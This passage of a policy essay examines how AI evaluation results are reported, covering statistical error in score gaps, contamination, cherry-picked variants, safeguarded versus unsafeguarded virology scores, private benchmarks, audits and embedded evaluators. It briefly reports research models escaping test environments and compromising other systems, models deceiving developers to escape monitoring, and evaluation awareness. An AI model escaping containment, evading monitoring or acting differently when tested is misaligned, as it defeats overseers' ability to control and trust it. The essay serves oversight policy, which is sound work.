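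Question-level results matter because the same two totals can support different conclusions. Suppose model A solves 80% of 500 tasks and model B solves 76%. Let b be the number of tasks that only A solved and c the number that only B solved. The standard error of the gap is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n,

where n is the number of tasks. If b = 50 and c = 30, the standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. If b = 110 and c = 90, the totals are identical, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5, and B could easily be the better model.

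The same data can reveal contamination if readers also know when each question became public. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a well-known case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, a split that extreme would happen by chance about once in 185,000 tries. The combined score of 50% would not have shown the difference between the two sets.

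A version identifier has to cover more than the weights, since an identifier for the weights alone would match both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A developer could publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the classifiers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders could compare the hashes in two documents to see whether both referred to the same model, but only an inspector with access to the files could check that the hashes matched them.

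### One release table with three facts added

Suppose a developer releases a closed model, and an outsider compares its published scores with those of its closest rival. The rival's scores come from a version without safeguards.

| Test | Tasks | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 500 | 80% | 76% |
| Virology | 100 | 35% | 55% |
| Hacking | 100 | Not reported | 60% |

The outsider would probably conclude that the new model is better at programming and less biologically dangerous. If the new model solved 50 tasks that the rival failed and the rival solved 30 that the new model failed, as in the first case above, the programming lead is statistically significant.

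Now the developer reveals that it tested ten variants on the programming test and published the highest score. If the variants were equally good and their errors correlate at 0.5, luck added about 1.9 points. The lead falls from four points to about two, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 5, so the outsider no longer has good evidence that the new model is better at programming. If the variants really differed in ability, more of the lead would remain, and the outsider could work out how much from their individual scores.

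Next, the developer publishes its virology results with and without safeguards. The 35% score came from the product, which refused half of the questions and got 70% of the others right. Without safeguards, the model scored 70% on the whole test, 15 points more than the rival. The 95% interval for that gap is wide (about 2 to 28 points), but the original conclusion was clearly wrong. The new model probably has more virology knowledge than its rival, and public protection depends on how well the safeguards work.

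Finally, the developer publishes a list of every test it ran. The list includes the hacking test, whose score was missing from the original table, though all the scores in that table were true. If the outsider had thought there was an even chance that the developer had run this test, the chance of a hidden score under Dye's model would have been 29% before the list came out, and it is now 100%. The outsider still can't tell whether the score was embarrassingly low or alarmingly high, but a regulator now knows which score to ask for.

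### Objections to these rules

If every model had to take the same five public tests, developers would tune their models to those tests. Truong and colleagues draw on economic models in which an evaluator reduces gaming by keeping part of the scoring secret or random. In one of these, the people being evaluated don't know how much each measure will count, so they spread their effort across all the measures. That result depends on assumptions, including that the people being evaluated dislike risk.

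A regulator could apply the idea by keeping 20 tests and drawing five at random once the developer has finalized the model. If the developer had tuned its model to five of the 20, an average of only 1.25 of those five would be drawn. It could still tune to all 20 with more work. Scores from different draws wouldn't be directly comparable, although the method of Ho and colleagues, which puts tests of different difficulty on one scale, could reduce that problem.

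Requiring developers to list every test might also discourage testing. A developer that expects a bad result could skip the test, and its list would then be complete but uninformative. This seems a serious objection to a listing rule on its own, but a weaker one if the law also requires a minimum set of tests. The EU Code partly does this by requiring evaluations of systemic risks, but it leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

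Some details could help an attacker, particularly the questions and successful answers in biological tests. Most of the proposed facts can be published without those details. To calculate the error in a comparison, a reader needs only each question's number and whether the model answered it correctly, which reveals no virology. Elicitation methods are harder to disclose safely, because an effective way of getting dangerous answers out of a model is itself hazardous. For those methods, the EU arrangement of giving officials the full account and the public a summary looks better than full publication or silence.

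The burden on developers is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A developer already knows its version numbers, settings and number of runs, so publishing them takes little work, but running a new set of tests properly takes much more. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, along with computing resources and staff. A regulator could require every frontier developer to publish the facts it already has and require only large companies to run new tests, much as California and New York reserve their fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

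Readers may also mistake a complete report for a good evaluation. Under the scoring Staufer and colleagues used, a report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for the review field. Publishing the fields without a total would make this mistake less likely.

### Public and private test questions

A regulator that requires common tests also has to decide who may see the questions. Keeping them private avoids most contamination, but outsiders then can't repeat the test and have to trust whoever runs it. Trusting a testing company can be difficult if it also sells services to the developers it ranks.

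Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring thresholds) private while publishing its design, which covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works this way. Its live questions are secret, but its publisher releases specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST likewise tests face-recognition systems on data it withholds from the companies that make them, and publishes detailed results.

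Test questions are harder to keep secret with closed AI models than in student exams, because querying a closed model sends every question to the developer's servers, whereas a student remembers only a few. The EU Code says that signatories won't store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission, but an evaluator might find it hard to detect a breach.

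*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats privacy as a two-sided problem, because developers want to protect their systems and evaluators want to protect their questions. One possible answer is a secure computing environment where the test can run without either party giving its material to the other. Google DeepMind announced a pilot in August 2026, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as the first of its kind.

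Private questions can still be faulty, and outsiders can't find the faults. OpenAI was able to audit SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks. An evaluator could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that others could check past scores.

Running public and private versions of one test would also give a direct estimate of contamination. Suppose a model scores 90% on the public version and 78% on the private one. The private questions might be harder, which the evaluator can check by running older models that finished training before either version existed. If those models score four points lower on the private version, difficulty explains about four of the 12 points, and the remaining eight suggest contamination or tuning.

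### Questions that need inside access

Even perfect disclosure of test results would leave some questions open. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. It adds that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. It proposes that independent auditors get secure access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

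The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, the auditor uses more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A regulator who requires an audit today would get better evidence than scores provide, but a company determined to deceive the auditor could still succeed.

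Some risks also arise before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, and that much depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has a stake in the proposal, but recent events support its argument. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Outsiders had no way to discover or verify this.

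Incident laws might not have revealed these cases either. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. The EU Code is broader and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but the report goes to authorities rather than the public.

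Outsiders also can't tell from scores whether a model suspected it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) explained in May that a main way to detect it is to look for signs of that suspicion in the model's reasoning. Developers decide whether evaluators can see that reasoning. A rule requiring developers to publish how often the reasoning expresses suspicion of a test would at least give outsiders a minimum figure for how often the model suspects one.

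OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results of such access useful.

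The public can't check what an embedded evaluator sees, so it has to judge the evaluator instead. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose the nature of their access and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's separate independence standard has large gaps. For example, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers.

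Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pays for a good result. Disclosure can't remove that incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A regulator could go further and choose the evaluator itself, so that the developer couldn't withhold an invitation.
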